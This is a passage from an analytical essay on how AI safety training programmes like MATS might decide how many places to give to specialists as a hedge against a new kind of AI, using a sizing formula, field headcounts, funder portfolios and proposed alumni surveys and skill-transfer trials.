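V = p × ln(x + t(1 − x)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x).

At the best x, the gain from moving one more place to the specialist course exactly equals the loss. Setting the slope of V to zero gives

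p(1 − t) ÷ (t + (1 − t)x) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − x).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p − t = (1 − t)x, so

x = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t).

When t is greater than p, the formula gives a negative number, so the best share is zero. Suppose one person in a group of 100 specializes in a new kind of AI. If t is 0.5, this raises the effective workforce from 50 to 50.5 if the new kind arrives, a gain of 1%, and lowers it from 100 to 99 if it doesn't, a loss of 1%. Specializing is then worthwhile only if the new kind is more likely than not. If t is 0.1, the gain is from 10 to 10.9, or 9%, so a chance of just over 10% is enough.

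The table uses the values of p from the earlier example, which were 0.18 for a median deadline of two years and 0.59 for 12 years. The middle column is for a director who thinks success matters three times as much if a new kind of AI arrives. The weighted chance is then 3p ÷ (3p + 1 − p), so 0.18 becomes 0.40.

| Transfer (t) | Specialists per 100 places, p = 0.18 | p = 0.18 with triple stakes | p = 0.59 |
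|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 33 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the central estimate of 60% transfer from other sciences, the rule gives no specialists in any column. Even that estimate overstates the case for specialists, because it describes the first day after the change, and people then recover. With two years left, a researcher would lose 8% of the remaining work in the central case and 26% in the worst, so the average t would be 0.92 or 0.74. It would fall as low as 0.42 only if the new system were very different and six months were left. At that t and a p of 0.59, the rule gives 29 specialists.

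The weight given to the stakes should reflect only how much more dangerous the new kind of AI would be. The earlier break-even rule valued a later researcher-year at three of today's, largely because few people would have worked on the new system. The logarithm already accounts for that scarcity, so using the factor of three as the weight would count it twice.

The formula also assumes that the specialists studied the right system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they did, and that otherwise they are as useful as anyone else who has to retrain. Then p becomes 0.3p ÷ (0.3p + 1 − p), so a value of 0.18 falls to 0.06 and a value of 0.59 falls to 0.30. The number of specialists falls from nine to zero in the top left-hand cell and from 54 to 22 in the top right-hand cell.

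Another assumption, that specialists are useless on today's systems, has the opposite effect. Few would be, and if they kept half their usefulness there, the top left-hand cell would rise from 9 to 27. The rule also leaves out what specialists teach their colleagues. And it treats a group of nine as nine separate contributions, though a hard theoretical problem might need a team of 20 to make any progress. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable. The comparison of p with t is more useful, because it shows that a director who expects skills to transfer well needs a strong reason to train specialists.

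### One programme and the whole field

Diminishing returns depend on how many people in total work on a problem, so the rule gives a share for the whole field. A single programme should compare that share with the proportion of the field already doing the work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 620 full-time technical staff at active organisations. Eight of them work on agent foundations and one, Byrnes, works on brain-like AI, together 1.5% of the total. If the right share were 9%, the field would need 55 such people, 46 more than it has.

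The size of the shortage depends on which researchers are counted. The list has another 29 people in groups that work on the safety of reinforcement learning, and much of their knowledge might apply to a brain-like system. Including them reduces the shortage to 17. The totals are also rough, since they come from estimates based on organisations' websites, and one reader objected that they miss many academics who don't work under the AI safety label.

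A programme that trusted the narrower count could justify giving 55 of its 100 places to specialists as a hedge, because its graduates would bring the field to 720 people, of whom 64 should be specialists. But if 20 programmes of that size made the same calculation separately, they would train 1,100 specialists when the enlarged field needed about 220 more. Programmes can avoid this by sharing their plans before they choose trainees.

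Kidd's donation followed this logic. In 2024, about half of the technical research that MATS supported was basic and half was applied, and Kidd thought this was a better overall mix than PIBBSS's more speculative one. But MATS and the AI companies already covered mainstream research, so Kidd wanted PIBBSS to stay unusual. In the 2026 interview, Kidd gave the same reason for not expanding MATS's governance work, saying that bigger programmes already covered governance.

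MATS's research mix in January 2026 was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. Kidd compared the programme to an index fund. Spreading work across these topics protects the programme if one of them proves useless, but protects it much less against a new kind of AI, which could set back evaluations, interpretability and control at the same time. The agency category is the closest to a hedge, and it combines the theory of goal-directed systems with work on cooperation between AIs and on AI sentience.

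Large funders spread their money in a similar way. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas, marking which ones it favoured and which had a high bar. In 2026, the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, said that one of its AI teams plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the others each cover a theme and hedge across different timelines. A funder with over $1 billion to commit in a year can afford both approaches, but a programme with 100 places may do better to choose one.

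Some funders are preparing for current methods to fail. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warned in February 2026 that methods for today's models may not work on future ones. It announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces about £5.6 million for the fund and describes a broad portfolio that includes complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography. Much of that work doesn't depend on how an LLM is built, so a programme could send its theorists to the Alignment Project instead of creating its own specialism.

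Several public lists can help a director see what is missing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), a project of Arb Research, sorts 800 links by research agenda. It lists 44 outputs on one popular method for breaking a model's activity into interpretable components, ten on agent foundations and six on brain-like AI. It also lists seven for an agenda based on the premise that today's tools for reading and steering models won't transfer if AI moves to very different hardware or software. The review needs checking, because a commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups it covers, found that the titles given for the group's three outputs didn't exist.

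An area may be empty for a good reason or because nobody has got round to it. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project, mainly because funders receive too few promising applications. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists gaps that a grantmaker has considered and wants to fill, which is better evidence that an area is worth working on than emptiness alone.

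### A review for each cohort

MATS planned three programmes for 2026, and the AI Futures Project revised its timelines about as often. A hedge chosen once a year could therefore be badly out of date by the last cohort. In January, Kidd used 2033 as a central date for strong AGI, with a 20% chance by 2028. By November, the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Before each cohort, a director should write down a median for the deadline, a yearly rate for the arrival of a new kind of AI and an estimate of transfer, each with its definition and source. The director should also decide what would change the plan. For example, the programme might drop an eight-week general course if the median fell below a year and a half, because at that point the course stops being worthwhile even in the favourable example. The director should also review the leading models, because some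 changes in them would directly affect the estimates.

| Change in the leading models | What to revise |
|---|---|
| They stop writing out their reasoning in readable text | Transfer for people who monitor reasoning |
| They keep learning after release | Transfer for people who test models before release or study their internals |
| Most of their ability no longer comes from predicting text | The chance that a new kind has arrived, and the stakes |
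| A rival design matches a recent LLM at a similar cost | The yearly rate, and the match of any course on that design |

Grants are a poor early signal. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) traces 18 research directions through 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, and finds that money and researchers' attention tend to arrive years apart, in either order. A director who waits for a funding call may therefore start too late.

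#### What to ask alumni

80,000 Hours praises training work for its quick feedback, since organisers can survey participants and improve the next version. That feedback can be misleading for a hedge, because alumni who work on LLMs will say they never use what they learned about other systems, even if the training was worthwhile preparation in case those systems became important.

Questions about what has already happened are more useful. Besides checking whether people kept to their original plans, a programme can ask whether they have moved to an unfamiliar type of model or research since the course, how many weeks they then took to get their first useful result, and what delayed them. The answers would give direct estimates of diversion and retooling time. Current estimates come mostly from other sciences.

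The programme should survey a random sample of alumni and follow up with those who don't reply, because alumni who volunteer tend to be the successful ones. For comparison, it should also survey people it nearly accepted, such as the 63 or so applicants on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026.

#### A trial against the clock

The best evidence on how well skills transfer would come from watching researchers switch to a different kind of AI. At the end of a cohort, a programme could give 20 fellows two days to find faults its staff had planted in an LLM, then two days to do the same in a system the fellows had never seen, such as an agent that learned entirely by reinforcement and uses no language. If they found an average of five faults in the first and three in the second, and the faults were equally hard to find, about 60% of their skill would have transferred. Repeating the second task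 after a few weeks of practice would show how fast people recover.

To test the hedge itself, the programme would randomly choose ten fellows to take the general course before the trial, and the other ten would take it afterwards. Everyone would use the same AI assistants, as they would at work. The main result would be how long each fellow took to report a reproducible fault, as confirmed by a checker who didn't know which group the fellow was in.

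Random choice matters because ability is hard to adjust for. MATS (2026) analyzed its selection process and found that application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but was unrelated to how well mentors thought they did. The trial should therefore reward finding the fault, not just writing code quickly. Mentors' opinions would not be a good substitute for timing participants, since their ratings of separate qualities mostly reflected a single overall impression.

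One cohort would be too small to give a clear answer. If the standard deviation of fellows' times were half the average time, comparing ten people with ten would give a margin of error of about 44% of that average. Pooling three cohorts would reduce it to about 25%, enough to detect a large benefit but not a modest one. The artificial system might also be easier to understand than a real successor to LLMs, and a trial lasting days can't reproduce nine months of retooling. But five days for 20 people would take less than 0.4 years of their combined time, and the trial would replace a guess that determines whether the sizing rule calls for any specialists.

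### Signs of too much hedging and of too little

Even a worthwhile hedge will usually turn out to be unnecessary, so an unused hedge isn't a sign of too much hedging. A better sign is that more than about one in 20 of the people who came to work on current systems never go back, because the general hedge in the earlier example stops being worthwhile at roughly that rate.

Another sign is that trainees choose a specialism because they enjoy it. Thomas Larsen, now at the AI Futures Project, recalls studying an abstract mathematical theory alone because it suited a liking for maths, with no view on which parts of alignment mattered. Larsen estimates that MATS made learning about alignment more than three times as fast. MATS chose this testimonial for its website, but the same mistake is easy to imagine in any specialist course. A director should ask each specialist which future system the work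 is for and what observation would show that it had failed. If several can't answer, or if the course still features a kind of AI that has become much less likely, the specialist work is probably continuing because people enjoy it and no longer serves as a hedge.

Too little hedging is harder to notice than too much, because everyone looks productive. One symptom would be fellows who can't say which features of LLMs their methods need. Another would be fellows adapting slowly in a switching trial when the programme has no alumni who can teach the unfamiliar system.

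The way a programme chooses mentors can also eliminate the hedge. MATS asks a committee of 20 to 40 leading researchers and strategists to rate potential mentors. Since such a committee will tend to favour work its members already value, MATS adds some mentors for diversity and sets minimum requirements for breadth. If only these added mentors work on anything besides LLMs, they will probably be the first cut when places are short.

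A programme that schedules time for a hedge can still lose it in practice. Kidd worried in 2024 that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, where there might be more funding. One participant reported that even AFFINE's organisers had to call a halt midway because people were concentrating on visible results.
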